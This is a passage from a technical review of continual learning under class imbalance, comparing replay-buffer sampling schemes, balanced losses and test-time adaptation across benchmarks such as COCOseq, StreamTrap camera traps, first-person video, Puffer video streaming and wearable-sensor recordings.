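SCALAR's equal-share target prevented collapse in these runs but limited specialisation. Under this target, 95 per cent of the pseudo-label weight should go to classes that are not in the stream. Under cautious updates, EATA's error fell by only three points over the five passes with this target, compared with nine with the true shares. Under fast updates, the true shares brought the error down to 37.3 per cent, the lowest in the table, with a clean error of 20.6 per cent. Fast updates can therefore help a model specialise if something else keeps its predictions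 from narrowing too far, although here they reduced clean accuracy by about three points compared with cautious updates.

The true class shares are unknown in deployment. A system could estimate them from its predictions, as the logit adjustment does, but the estimate becomes unreliable just when the network starts to collapse. An equal-share target avoids this problem because it does not depend on the predictions, but it keeps pushing some pictures towards absent classes. The one-picture-per-class memory of Hwang and colleagues needs no prior, so it does not require choosing between the two.

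## Controlled tests with labels: how often a class must return to be remembered

With true labels, a network no longer learns from its own mistakes. Suppose it gives a badger picture a probability of 0.1 for badger and 0.9 for boar. Entropy minimisation would lower the badger logit further. Labelled training usually minimises the cross-entropy L = −log p_y instead, where y is the correct class. Its derivative is

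∂L/∂z_c = p_c − 1 for the correct class, and p_c for every other class.

For the same picture, this gives −0.9 for badger and +0.9 for boar, so the step corrects the mistake. Labels also make it possible to set a replay buffer's quotas by true class.

But labels can't supply pictures of a class that has stopped appearing. The loss on every labelled boar picture has a derivative of +p_lynx with respect to the lynx logit, so training on it pushes that logit down, and nothing pushes it up until a lynx returns or the system replays one. Labels don't change the class shares either, so a species that makes up 0.1 per cent of the stream still supplies only one training picture in a thousand. Retention may therefore depend on both how many examples a class has and how often it comes back.

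### Forgetting on head and tail classes

*Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* (Kim, Jeong and Kim, 2020) measured forgetting separately for common and rare classes. Its COCOseq stream has 35,072 training photographs covering 70 classes of object, and a photograph can have several labels. The classes arrive in four blocks, and the network sees each photograph once. Common classes have more than 900 training examples and rare classes fewer than 200, but the test set has 100 photographs of every class.

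In a preliminary test with three blocks, the rarer classes in each block lost more than the common ones. This happened with both replay and elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier classes. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the buffer, which copies the skew of the stream.

The replay baseline used *reservoir sampling*. Once the buffer's m places are full, the nth picture enters with probability m/n and replaces a random stored one, so every picture so far has the same chance of being in the buffer. A 1,000-place buffer then holds, on average, one example of a class that makes up 0.1 per cent of the stream, however long the stream runs. About 37 per cent of the time it holds none. If each update replays ten stored pictures, a single stored example comes up about once in 100 updates.

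*Partitioning reservoir sampling* gives each class c a target share of the buffer,

q_c = n_c^ρ / Σ_k n_k^ρ,

where n_c is the number of examples seen so far. With ρ = 1, the buffer copies the stream, and with ρ = 0, every class gets an equal share. Suppose the stream has delivered 9,000 deer, 900 boar and 100 badgers, and the buffer has 1,000 places. The targets are 900, 90 and 10 for ρ = 1, about 703, 222 and 74 for ρ = 0.5, and 333 each for ρ = 0. Kim and colleagues kept ρ between −0.2 and 0.2, and performance declined as they moved away from balance.

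A new picture enters the memory with a probability equal to its class's target divided by the number of pictures of that class seen so far. With equal targets, a deer picture has a 3.7 per cent chance of entering, and a badger picture always enters. If a picture has several labels, the probability depends largely on the rarest one. To make room, the method removes a picture from a class that exceeds its target and avoids removing pictures that also show a class short of examples.

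The table gives results on COCOseq with 2,000 places. The first number in each cell is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes in the group. The second is forgetting, the normalised fall from the best score to the final one.

| Method | Majority classes | Moderate classes | Minority classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 18.5 / 100 | 6.7 / 100 | 0.0 / 100 |
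| Reservoir sampling | 67.0 / 15.0 | 47.8 / 32.8 | 14.5 / 55.6 |
| Partitioning reservoir sampling | 65.4 / 22.0 | 52.5 / 27.2 | 34.5 / 26.2 |
| All classes mixed, one pass | 72.9 / – | 53.2 / – | 12.7 / – |

Partitioning lowered the score on the majority classes by less than two points and raised it on the minority classes by 20. But a network trained on all the classes mixed together, which had no earlier block to forget, scored only 12.7 on the minority classes (last row). Their low score under plain reservoir sampling therefore probably comes largely from how little the network learned about them in the first place. A balanced buffer helps with this too, because the network trains on the few rare examples many times.

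### Rare classes can fail without any forgetting

A 2026 study separates the two problems more cleanly. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Aware Analytic Class-Incremental Learning for Long-Tailed Distributions*, tested methods that freeze a large pretrained network and fit only a linear classifier on its features. If Z holds one feature vector per row and Y holds the labels, ridge regression gives the classifier's weights as

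W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix and λ limits the size of the weights. Both ZᵀZ and ZᵀY are sums over pictures. The learner can add the contribution of each new block, discard the pictures, and still obtain the weights it would have got from all the data at once. The order of the classes has no effect, so the procedure doesn't forget.

GACL, which uses a matrix inverse to compute its classifier weights, still failed on rare classes. On a version of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, it recognised 95.4 per cent of pictures from the most frequent classes but 12.5 per cent from the least frequent. Its overall accuracy was 48.8 per cent, compared with 81.2 per cent at a ratio of 10. Tran and colleagues trace the failure to the inverse. The examples of a rare class vary in few directions of feature space, and the inverse amplifies noise in the directions they poorly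 cover. Raising the regularisation strength, λ, reduces this noise but also shrinks the weights that common classes need.

Their remedy creates extra feature vectors for the smaller classes. It picks two examples z₁ and z₂ of the same class and a random weight γ between 0 and 1, computes γz₁ + (1 − γ)z₂, and rescales the result to length one. It repeats this until each class in the block has as many vectors as the largest one, up to a cap. Tail accuracy rose to 38.0 per cent and head accuracy stayed at 95.3. Using variation from other classes can help the tail more. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions, one such variant reached a tail accuracy of 64.1 per cent, compared with 49.7 for mixing within a class, but lowered head accuracy by about two points.

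SimpleCIL, a much simpler classifier, did better still on CIFAR-100, reaching 80.4 per cent overall. It stores an average feature vector for each class and compares new pictures with these averages. An average doesn't grow with the number of pictures behind it, so a common class gains no advantage from its size. Only a stronger regression method combined with the synthetic features beat it, at 82.7 per cent. With a different pretrained network, SimpleCIL fell to 55.3 per cent and the same combination scored 68.6, so SimpleCIL depends on good features.

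### Accuracy by rate of return

*Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues, 2022) studies recurrence in streams of up to 1,000 steps. At each step, the network trains on a few classes drawn at random, and a class can return many times. The main experiments use no replay, but they do use *masking*, which computes the loss only over the outputs of classes in the current batch. If a batch has no lynx, a boar picture doesn't push the lynx logit down directly, though it still changes features that both species share.

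In one test on CIFAR-100, each step contained ten classes, and some classes were much more likely to be chosen than others. The table gives the average accuracy over the last 100 of 1,000 steps for the narrowest and widest networks tested.

| Chance of appearing in a step | Expected appearances | Narrowest network | Widest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | Fewer than 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
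| 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 to 10 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 15.4% | 32.0% |
| 0.1 or more | 100 or more | 41.4% | 45.9% |

The zeros in the first row are weak evidence of forgetting, because many of those classes probably never appeared. In the other rows, classes that returned less often also had fewer training sessions, so we can't separate the effect of longer gaps from the effect of less training. Lesort and colleagues also tracked accuracy over time and found that only the most frequent classes kept improving.

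They compared the results with a hypothetical learner that scores 80 per cent on a class whenever it appears and forgets it completely at the next step. This learner would average 8 per cent on a class that appears in a tenth of the steps. The real network did better, but still far worse than a learner that never forgets.

When every class had the same chance of returning, classes that returned more than once every ten steps reached over half the accuracy of a network trained on shuffled data. This threshold isn't universal, since widening the network doubled accuracy on classes that returned every 10 to 100 steps. Longer streams helped when classes returned less often. More passes over each step's data improved accuracy up to a point, after which the network forgot more than it learned.

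*Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (Hemati, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) also found that repetition makes a network harder to disrupt. In its streams of 500 steps, each class returned with a probability of 0.2 per step after its first appearance. Early on, accuracy on a class fell to zero as soon as the class was missing from a step. Later, the network kept more and more of that accuracy. A network without replay trailed one with replay by about 25 points after 100 steps and by 7 after 500. The parameters of the early layers stabilized, while those of the last layers kept changing.

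A network can retain some of what it learned about a class even after its accuracy on that class collapses. Lesort and colleagues trained a network on five CIFAR-100 classes and then on a series of other tasks with scrambled pixels. Accuracy on the original classes collapsed between visits, even when they returned every five tasks. But when the researchers gave the network one more pass over the original task, its accuracy afterwards fell only slowly as the number of tasks in between grew, and it tended to rise with regular visits. Much of the loss was therefore recoverable, as in shallow forgetting. However, the whole network could change during the extra pass, so the test doesn't show that the features alone still separated the classes.

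### Replaying what the stream does not repeat

Common classes keep reappearing in the stream, so a system can reserve replay for less common ones. Lesort and colleagues' *frequency replay* counts how often each class has appeared and replays those that return once every 10 to 100 steps. It skips rarer classes to limit computation. The method must see a class about three times before it treats the class's rate as known. The buffer stores 200 images of every class, including those the system doesn't replay, so the method saves computation but not storage.

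The test of frequency replay used 100 classes from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, with the pictures distorted differently at each step. Frequency replay increased the amount of training by 21 per cent, whereas replaying every past class would have increased it by 873 per cent. Over ten runs, it did better than random replay with the same amount of training, both on average and in the target range (p = 0.04). Accuracy also rose for some classes with expected rates below that range. A few of these happened to appear several times early in the stream, so the system counted them as frequent enough to replay.

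Hemati and colleagues changed the contents of the buffer instead. In their unbalanced streams, a frequent class appears in every step once it has been introduced, while an infrequent class returns with a probability of 0.1. They report accuracy on *missing classes*, which the network has seen before but which are absent from the current step. Frequent classes are never missing in these streams, so this accuracy covers only infrequent classes.

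They compared three ways of filling a buffer with 2,000 places. Reservoir sampling keeps classes in roughly the same proportions as the stream, and a *class-balanced buffer* gives each class the same quota. Their *frequency-aware buffer* gives larger quotas to classes that have appeared in fewer steps, and lends any unused places to more frequent classes. The table shows the final accuracy on CIFAR-100.

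| Buffer | 10 of 100 classes infrequent: missing classes | All classes | 50 of 100 infrequent: missing classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 58.0% | 8.0% | 40.8% |
| Reservoir | 11.4% | 57.7% | 20.5% | 45.6% |
| Class-balanced | 30.9% | 59.5% | 35.7% | 52.0% |
| Frequency-aware | 52.2% | 60.8% | 40.9% | 54.2% |

Differences in how many buffer places each infrequent class gets roughly account for much of this. With ten infrequent classes, reservoir sampling gives each about 2 places, the class-balanced buffer gives each 20, and the frequency-aware buffer gives each about 105 if its quotas are inversely proportional to the number of appearances. With 50 infrequent classes, the frequency-aware buffer gives each only about 36 under the same rule, which is consistent with its smaller lead over the class-balanced buffer.

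With ten infrequent classes, the frequency-aware buffer beat reservoir sampling by 41 points on missing classes but by only 3 on all classes. On Tiny ImageNet, replay with a frequency-aware buffer raised the score on missing classes from 2.0 to 22.0 per cent, but replay would have seemed useless judged by the average over all classes, which was 33.5 per cent without it and 33.0 with it.

Too large a quota for rare classes can also lower overall accuracy. Hemati and colleagues combined the buffers with ER-ACE, a replay method that has its own way of protecting old classes. With half the CIFAR-100 classes infrequent, switching from the class-balanced to the frequency-aware buffer raised accuracy on missing classes from 52.4 to 59.4 per cent but lowered the overall average from 58.2 to 56.0.

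### How much the choice of pictures adds

Once each class has its places, a system still has to choose which pictures to keep. *CARES* (Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for this on an imbalanced CIFAR-100 stream with 20 blocks of five classes and a buffer of only 100 places. The method divides the places about equally between the classes seen so far. Within each class, it uses features from a frozen network to choose pictures that represent the rest, and gives less weight to isolated pictures and near-duplicates.

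Choosing pictures at random from the whole stream gave 44.7 per cent accuracy. Filling equal quotas at random gave 52.9 per cent and the full method gave 54.9 per cent, so most of the improvement came from the quotas. Careful selection without quotas reached only about 47 per cent. When the stream was balanced, filling quotas at random improved on plain random choice by half a point, well within the variation between runs.

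These scores are averages over the 20 blocks, with no separate result for rare classes. The tests also gave the network the block each picture came from, so it chose among only five classes, which is far easier. In another test on CIFAR-100 with 200 places, CARES scored 63.6 per cent with this information and 9.8 per cent without it.

The forgetting scores also need careful interpretation. As Kim and colleagues point out, forgetting compares a network only with its own earlier best, so a network that never learned a class well has little accuracy to lose on it. On the imbalanced stream, the strongest competing method had average forgetting of 0.022, compared with 0.082 for CARES, but its final accuracy was 7.6 points lower than CARES's.

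### Food photographs and program code

*Dual-Imbalance Continual Learning for Real-World Food Recognition* (Zhang and He, 2026) studies these problems on more practical data, a set of food photographs where a few dishes are common and most are rare. The number of new dishes also varies widely from one step to the next. The paper's system, DIME, keeps a pretrained network frozen and trains a small add-on module (an adapter) at each step. It then merges the new adapter with the accumulated one, weighting each by the number of classes it covers.

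Within a step, DIME counters the skew with *Balanced Softmax*, which adds log π_c to the logit of each class c during training. Weerasinghe and colleagues used the same term without labels, estimating π_c from the network's predictions, whereas DIME computes it from label counts. The term lowers the logits of rare dishes relative to those of common ones, so the network has to learn higher raw logits for rare dishes to fit the labels. Because π_c is a dish's share of the current step only, the term does not help the network remember dishes from earlier steps.

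On VFN186-LT, a dataset of 186 foods, DIME reached a final accuracy of 69.1 per cent, compared with 66.2 for the best competing method. On a related dataset, Zhang and He added the components one at a time, and accuracy rose from 66.7 to 69.3 per cent. Balanced Softmax, the component aimed at rare dishes, contributed 0.6 points of the gain. They break the results down by the number of dishes in a step, but a large step can contain both common and rare dishes, so the breakdown doesn't show accuracy on the rare ones.

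Giving rare classes more weight is not always safe in such a stream. *Dynamic Distillation and Gradient Consistency for Robust Long-Tailed Incremental Learning* (2026) argues that weighted losses and oversampling, applied directly, often increase interference between old and new classes and so worsen forgetting. Zhang and He describe a possible mechanism in which rare classes and small steps produce noisy updates that disturb what the network learned earlier.

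In *Frequency-Aware Continual Learning for Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection with Large Language Models*, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to detect eight kinds of vulnerability in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Developers often can't repair a flaw in these programs after release. The researchers sorted 22,330 contracts by date, divided them into four periods and trained the model on each period in turn. The mix of vulnerabilities changed between periods. "Frequency" in the title refers to a mathematical decomposition of the model's updates, not to how common a vulnerability is.

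The replay buffer holds 2,000 programs and has no quotas for vulnerabilities. After each period, the system computes the model's loss ℓ_i on every stored program and replays program i with a probability proportional to exp(ℓ_i / 2). A rare vulnerability that the model has begun to miss should therefore be replayed more often. But the increase is small, because the loss is an average over eight yes-or-no answers. If the model assigns a probability of 0.01 to a vulnerability that is present and gets the other seven answers exactly right, the loss is 0.58. The program is then only a third more likely to be replayed than one with zero loss.

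After all four periods, the average Micro-F1 score was 0.802, about 3.5 per cent below that of models trained separately for each period. Micro-F1 pools all the answers before computing precision and recall, so common vulnerabilities dominate it, and a model could stop detecting a rare one with little effect on the score.

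## Evidence from naturally occurring streams

In nearly all the tests described so far, apart from those on Huang and colleagues' smart contracts, the experimenters chose how rare each class was and when it came back. The studies below keep the class frequencies and timing found in recordings of animals, people and network traffic. Most of them update their models with true labels.

### Camera traps, month by month

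Jeon and colleagues built the StreamTrap benchmark from 546 cameras, each with more than 1,000 pictures spanning at least six months. They divided each camera's pictures into 30-day intervals and merged any interval with fewer than 200 pictures into a neighbouring one. After each interval, the model can train on all the labelled pictures so far and must then classify pictures from the next interval. The test pictures are balanced between species, and the score is class-balanced accuracy, averaged over the intervals. The model also receives a list of the species that live near the camera.

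That model is BioCLIP 2, a large network trained on pictures of living things. With its weights frozen, it scored above 90 per cent at 161 sites and between 50 and 80 per cent at another 162.

The species counts at these sites are severely skewed. On average, the two most common species at a site have about 4,500 pictures combined, and the two rarest have about 49. The mix of species also changes over time. To measure this, Jeon and colleagues add up the absolute changes in each species' share between consecutive intervals, as in the theorists' V_T, and then average these sums. The average was 0.12 at one example site and 0.77 at another. A value of 0.77 means that about 39 per cent of the pictures would have to change species to turn a typical interval's mix into the next one's.

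The first method tested was plain fine-tuning, which updates every parameter on all past labels with ordinary cross-entropy. At 20 sites chosen to span the range of difficulty, its accuracy averaged 53.2 per cent, compared with 75.8 per cent for the frozen model. It did worse than the frozen model at every site, and at one, accuracy fell from 66.0 to 11.4 per cent. The method had access to every old picture, so a lack of replay cannot explain the lower accuracy.

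Changes over time are not the whole explanation either. Jeon and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each site on labelled pictures from all the intervals and tested it on held-out pictures from the same intervals. Oracles trained with plain fine-tuning still did worse than the frozen model at 214 of the 546 sites.

Some of this loss could be an appropriate response to a skewed prior, and the balanced tests can't show whether plain fine-tuning raised or lowered accuracy on the stream.

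### A balanced loss and low-rank updates

Jeon and colleagues' remedy combines two existing techniques. One is Balanced Softmax, the loss that Zhang and He used for food photographs. Jeon and colleagues calculate it using each species' share of all the training pictures so far.

Suppose a camera has supplied 900 boar and 10 lynxes, and the network gives the two species equal logits on every picture. Under ordinary cross-entropy, each boar picture pushes the lynx logit down with a gradient of 0.5, and each lynx picture pushes it up with a gradient of the same size. The totals are 450 down and 5 up. Balanced Softmax gives lynx a probability of 10/910, or 0.011, so each boar picture pushes the lynx logit down by 0.011 and each lynx picture pushes it up by 0.989. Both totals are 9.9, so they cancel, and the imbalance alone no longer moves the logit. A species with no training pictures gets a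 probability of zero during training, so the loss doesn't directly push its logit down.

The other technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which limits how much the updates can change. It freezes the original weight matrices and adds a small learned term to those in the network's attention layers:

W′ = W + BA,

where B has only 8 columns and A only 8 rows. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B and A together contain 16,000 numbers instead of a million. However long the training lasts, BA can respond to at most eight directions of its input.

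Neither the balanced loss nor LoRA helped much alone. In a test of the oracle at 20 sites, plain fine-tuning scored 85.9 per cent, the balanced loss 85.1, LoRA 86.0 and the two together 90.3. If a skewed prior had been the only problem, the balanced loss should have corrected it without LoRA. Jeon and colleagues suggest that LoRA keeps the adaptation stable while the loss corrects for the imbalance. Alternatively, a fully adjustable network may memorise the few rare pictures when the loss gives them so much weight.

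With both techniques, the model trained on past intervals averaged 82.2 per cent at the original 20 sites, 6.4 points above the frozen model. The eight sites where the frozen model scored about 70 per cent or less gained 16 points on average. At the other 12 sites, the average change was close to zero, and scores fell at five. A group whose frozen model already works well therefore has little to gain from these updates and may lose accuracy.

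The oracle with both techniques reached 90.4 per cent at the same sites. Jeon and colleagues attribute the gap of about 8 points mainly to changes between intervals, but the oracle was also trained on more images, which probably accounts for some of the gap.

### Repairs after each update

Three further steps can reduce that gap. *Logit calibration* adds a constant γ to the logits of species that were absent or very rare in the training pictures, as in the correction that Mai and colleagues studied. *Weight interpolation* mixes the original parameters θ with the updated ones θ′:

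θ(α) = αθ + (1 − α)θ′.

*Model selection* keeps the models from all past intervals and uses the one that best suits the next interval. For example, last spring's model may suit this spring better than the model from the winter that just ended.

Jeon and colleagues tested these steps at 50 more sites, all chosen because the oracle beat the frozen model there. The updated model scored 79.8 per cent. Calibration raised this to 83.7, interpolation to 83.2 and model selection to 86.1, close to the oracle's 87.0. The gain from calibration suggests that some of the loss was shallow.

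These gains are upper limits, because Jeon and colleagues used the test pictures' labels to pick the best settings and past models. A deployed system would have to choose them before the next interval's pictures arrived.

### When to stop, and when to skip an update

At eight sites with more than a year of pictures, Jeon and colleagues stopped the updates at different stages and tested each resulting model on later intervals.

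| Share of intervals used before freezing | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced accuracy | 76.2% | 73.1% | 77.8% | 82.7% | 84.9% |

After a quarter of the intervals, the model was 3 points worse than if it had never been updated. Accuracy then rose with further updates, so a group that judged the method after a few months might have abandoned it too early. But each column tests its model on a different set of pictures, because a model frozen later has fewer intervals left to be tested on. Some of the rise could therefore come from easier pictures late in the stream.

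A single update can also lower accuracy a lot. Jeon and colleagues used data from 80 sites to assemble equal numbers of cases in which updating would raise or lower accuracy on the next interval. In the cases where updating did harm, accuracy was 65.3 per cent with the update and 86.2 per cent without it. In the cases where updating helped, accuracy was 89.6 per cent with the update and 64.6 per cent without it. Because the two kinds of case were balanced by design, these figures do not measure how often an update does harm in practice.

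Two simple rules for deciding whether to update the model were correct only 47 to 48 per cent of the time, no better than a coin toss. One triggers an update when the model's average confidence on the newly arrived pictures is low, and the other when the features of those pictures are far from the class averages of earlier ones. Both rules are based on the pictures that have just arrived, but the benefit of an update depends on which animals appear next.

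### Species with fewer than ten pictures

The main StreamTrap test leaves out any species with fewer than ten pictures in an interval, because so few pictures give an unreliable score. These are often the species that ecologists care about most. In an appendix, Jeon and colleagues add these species to the tests at ten sites, but not to the training pictures. They also report results when the model must choose from all 1,096 species in StreamTrap instead of a local list. Both updated models in the table use the balanced loss and LoRA.

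| Model | Main test | Rare species added | 1,096 candidate species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 82.5% | 73.1% | 37.8% |
| Updated on past intervals | 83.7% | 73.4% | 76.7% |
| Oracle, trained on all intervals | 88.3% | 66.8% | 86.1% |

Including the rare species moved the oracle from almost 6 points above the frozen model to more than 6 points below it. Accuracy on the rare species must have fallen much further than the average. If half of the tested species were rare, for example, the figures would imply that the frozen model was about 64 per cent accurate on them and the oracle about 45 per cent.

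Jeon and colleagues hypothesise that the oracle adapted too closely to the common species and lost some of the original network's ability to recognise rare ones. Even a balanced loss and restricted updates did not protect species missing from the training pictures. The model updated on past intervals remained about as accurate on rare species as the frozen model, but its small advantage almost disappeared. This evidence comes from only ten sites, and no other part of StreamTrap tests such species.

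Without a list of local species, the updated model was 39 points better than the frozen one, but with a list it was only about 1 point better, as the last column of the table shows. Much of what the model learned in the test without a list may have been which species live near the camera. A ranger could supply that information without any model training.

### First-person video: forgetting measured when an action returns

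Camera traps show whether a model works next month, but StreamTrap does not track what happens to one species between visits. *EgoAdapt* (De Lange, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2023) tracked this for human actions, using video from head-mounted cameras worn by 50 people in everyday life. A model trained on other people's video had to name the action in each 2.1-second clip with a verb and a noun. Of the 2,740 possible actions, each wearer did a few often and most rarely. The model predicted the actions in four clips at a time, then received the labels and updated.

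Such a recording has no separate test set for each action, so De Lange and colleagues defined *re-exposure forgetting*. Suppose someone chops an onion at time t and next does so at time e. Just before the update at time e, the researchers take all the earlier onion-chopping clips and compute

RF = average of [ loss of the model at time e − loss of the model just after time t ].

A positive value means updates on other actions have raised the loss on onion chopping. The stream determines how long each gap lasts.

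The recordings of ten wearers contained 782 such returns, covering 270 actions. Without replay, loss on the old clips rose by an average of 2.6 over the gap, and it rose more over longer gaps. If the loss is ordinary cross-entropy, the probability given to the right answer had typically fallen to about a thirteenth of its earlier value. With a replay buffer of 64 clips, loss fell by an average of 0.63, so the model fitted the old clips better after the gap than before it. However, the model had already trained on these clips, and replaying stored clips lowers their loss whether or not the model would recognise a new clip of the same action.

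The other results make that distinction important. De Lange and colleagues measured class-balanced accuracy both *online*, on each clip before the model trained on it, and in *hindsight*, by running the final model over the whole recording. The table gives averages for 40 wearers.

| Method | Online | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest labels | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| No replay | 6.0% | 5.0% |
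| Replay, random sample of the stream | 5.9% | 24.9% |
| Replay, class-balanced | 5.9% | 34.2% |
| No replay, ten updates per batch | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Class-balanced replay, ten updates per batch | 10.6% | 77.7% |

All of these methods improved on the frozen model, which scored 1.2 per cent. Class-balanced replay was best at preserving recognition of old clips but hardly improved recognition of new ones. By contrast, in the constructed streams of Hemati and colleagues, balanced buffers raised accuracy on separate test pictures of missing classes.

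A model can also raise its online accuracy on such a recording by following the current run of an action more closely, without getting better at recognising an action that returns. In the ten development recordings, 76 per cent of steps repeated the previous action, which is why copying the latest labels beat a model that made one update per batch. Making ten updates per batch instead of one raised the gain over the frozen model from 6.3 to 12.1 points on repeated actions, but only from 2.8 to 3.0 points where the action changed.

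Without replay, forgetting also affected the layers before the final one. De Lange and colleagues fitted a new classifier to the features of each final model, using the wearer's whole recording. It reached 46.9 per cent with features from the model trained with replay and 19.6 per cent with features from the model trained without replay. They trained and tested this classifier on the same clips, so the figures show how well the features separate clips the model has already seen.

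### Network traffic: which samples to keep

Rare patterns in network traffic are often unlabeled, so a replay buffer can't reserve quotas for them. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) studies this problem on Puffer, a public research service that streams live television. A model on Puffer's server predicts how long the next piece of video will take to reach a viewer, and the server uses the prediction to choose the picture quality. Most connections behave alike, but the rare ones matter because a bad prediction can make the video stall.

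Puffer's developers retrained the predictor every day on a million random samples from the previous two weeks. Over almost 900 days, this reduced the share of viewing time spent stalled by only about 4 per cent, compared with a version they never retrained. Dietmüller and colleagues blame the random selection, which fills the training set with ordinary connections.

Their system, Memento, discards samples from crowded regions instead. It groups similar samples into batches of 256 and measures the distance d between the distributions of every two batches. The density around a batch b is then proportional to

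ρ(b) ∝ average over all batches b′ of exp(−d(b, b′)² / 2h²),

where h = 0.1 sets how close two batches must be to count as neighbours. Memento computes this for the network's predictions and for the true outcomes and takes the smaller value, so a batch counts as rare if it is unusual in either respect. While the memory is too full, Memento discards one batch at a time at random, with a probability proportional to exp(ρ/T). With T = 0.01, a batch with a density of 0.30 is about 150 times as likely to go as one with a density of 0.25. Memento retrains the predictor only when the stored samples cover enough new ground.

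Memento ran on Puffer for 292 days, delivered nearly 11 years of viewing, and retrained the predictor only seven times. Viewers spent 14 per cent less time stalled than with the never-retrained model, and picture quality was about 0.1 per cent worse. The reduction in stalling was about 3.5 times that from daily random retraining, but this comparison is indirect because the daily system ended soon after the trial began.

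Random discarding helps because faulty measurements also look rare, and a rule that keeps rare samples would keep them too. A second version always discarded the densest batch, so it hardly ever discarded an unusual sample. It reduced stalls by about as much as the first version but lowered picture quality by 4.4 per cent, and in an earlier trial this kind of selection had severely harmed average performance.

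Other selection rules had similar problems when Dietmüller and colleagues replayed recorded traffic. Keeping the samples with the highest loss gave at best about half of Memento's improvement on the worst predictions, and favoring those samples slightly more made the model much worse on ordinary traffic. Keeping the samples on which several models disagreed worked better than Memento at first, but noise built up in the memory and the improvement eventually shrank to less than a third of Memento's.

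None of the Puffer results tracks a particular rare class over time, but Dietmüller and colleagues did this with simulated data-centre traffic. One kind of traffic was always present. Of two rarer kinds, one made up 1.3 per cent of the total and appeared every fifth round, and the other made up 0.5 per cent and appeared every tenth. With a memory of 20,000 samples, Memento and a method that balances its memory by class and loss kept recognising the rare kinds. A random sample kept too few of them, and a memory of the latest samples lost them between appearances.

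### Wearable sensors, without labels

Motion sensors worn through an ordinary day record long runs of sitting or sleeping and only short spells of other activities. Zhou, Xie and Jie (2026), in *Temporal Structure Matters for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation in Wearable Human Activity Recognition*, kept two such sets of recordings, HARTH and CAPTURE-24, in their original order. They used six pairs of people from each set, training a network on one person in each pair and adapting it to the other without labels. The table gives the average macro-F1, which weights every activity equally. SIGHT is their own method.

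| Method | HARTH | CAPTURE-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 66.9 | 41.4 |
| TENT | 68.5 | 41.3 |
| SAR | 60.1 | 28.8 |
| NOTE | 55.7 | 37.8 |
| SIGHT | 76.7 | 48.8 |

SAR and NOTE both did worse than the frozen model, even though NOTE was designed for streams with runs. NOTE had raised class-balanced accuracy by 12 points on the ten-class constructed stream, but for one pair in HARTH it lowered the score from 96.5 to 56.9. The sensor networks and the kind of shift differ from those in the image tests, so these results don't identify what went wrong. They do show that a method can succeed on a constructed skew and fail on a real one.

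An earlier test by Gong and colleagues found a similar result. On recordings from seven people in HARTH, recomputing the batch statistics raised the average error from 62.6 to 68.6 per cent. The error fell for three people and rose for four.

SIGHT leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output probabilities p_t:

q_t ∝ p_t · [(1 − λ) q_{t−1} + λρ_t].

The corrected answer q_t depends partly on the previous one, q_{t−1}. SIGHT predicts the features it would see if the previous activity were continuing and measures the distance D between the predicted and actual features. It then sets λ = 1 − exp(−D²). When D is 0.1, λ is 0.01 and the previous activity dominates. When D is 1, λ is 0.63 and most of the weight moves to ρ_t, which favours activities whose typical features lie in the direction of the change.

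SIGHT also multiplies ρ_t by the square root of each activity's recent share of the predictions. In HARTH, when the model stops predicting an activity, that activity's share falls to about 0.6 per cent of its earlier value within 100 seconds, and the square root falls to about 8 per cent of its earlier value. When a person starts cycling after an hour at a desk, the model therefore has a prior against cycling. Removing this component nevertheless lowered the average score on both sets, by 3 points on HARTH and 1 on CAPTURE-24. The published averages do not show which activities gained from the component.

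### Recorded and constructed streams compared

A recorded stream can show how often updating helps across real sites or users. StreamTrap's results varied too much between sites to be predicted from any single constructed stream. A recording also preserves links between a class and its surroundings. In CLAD-C, a chronological driving dataset with six classes, cars are common and tricycles are rare. *Prototype-Sample Relation Distillation* (2023) notes that changes between day and night can leave some classes absent. If tricycles are absent at night, a model could learn to treat darkness as evidence against them.

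In natural streams, class frequencies and image conditions often change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. If accuracy on tricycles falls after a night of driving, the cause could be the absence of tricycles or the change in light. StreamTrap has the same problem because the vegetation and weather change along with the species. In constructed streams such as Weerasinghe and colleagues' version of ImageNet-C, every class appears under every corruption, so an experimenter can remove a class while keeping the image conditions the same.

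In fraud and malware streams, someone may bring a class back on purpose, which an experimenter's fixed schedule leaves out. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (2025) warns that launderers can return to an old tactic once it has disappeared from the latest training data. It also finds little research on continual learning for fraud detection. *MADAR* (2025) describes how attackers similarly use old malware strains to get past a classifier trained only on new ones. A long absence therefore doesn't make a class unlikely to return, because attackers have a reason to use it again once the model has forgotten it.

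Recorded streams provide the weakest evidence about the rarest classes. Re-exposure forgetting can be measured only for actions that recur before the recording ends, and even these may have very few examples. If a model recognises 70 per cent of lynxes, an accuracy estimate based on ten lynx pictures has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A constructed test can use hundreds of pictures of each absent class and repeat the same absence many times.

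## When forgetting a rare class is acceptable

Most of the studies above count any loss on a rare class as damage. Some researchers object that preserving every ability may make a model worse at the tasks it still has to do.

### The case for forgetting

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, judge a learner by its average reward over an unlimited future,

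r̄ = lim inf E[(1/T) Σ R_t] as T → ∞,

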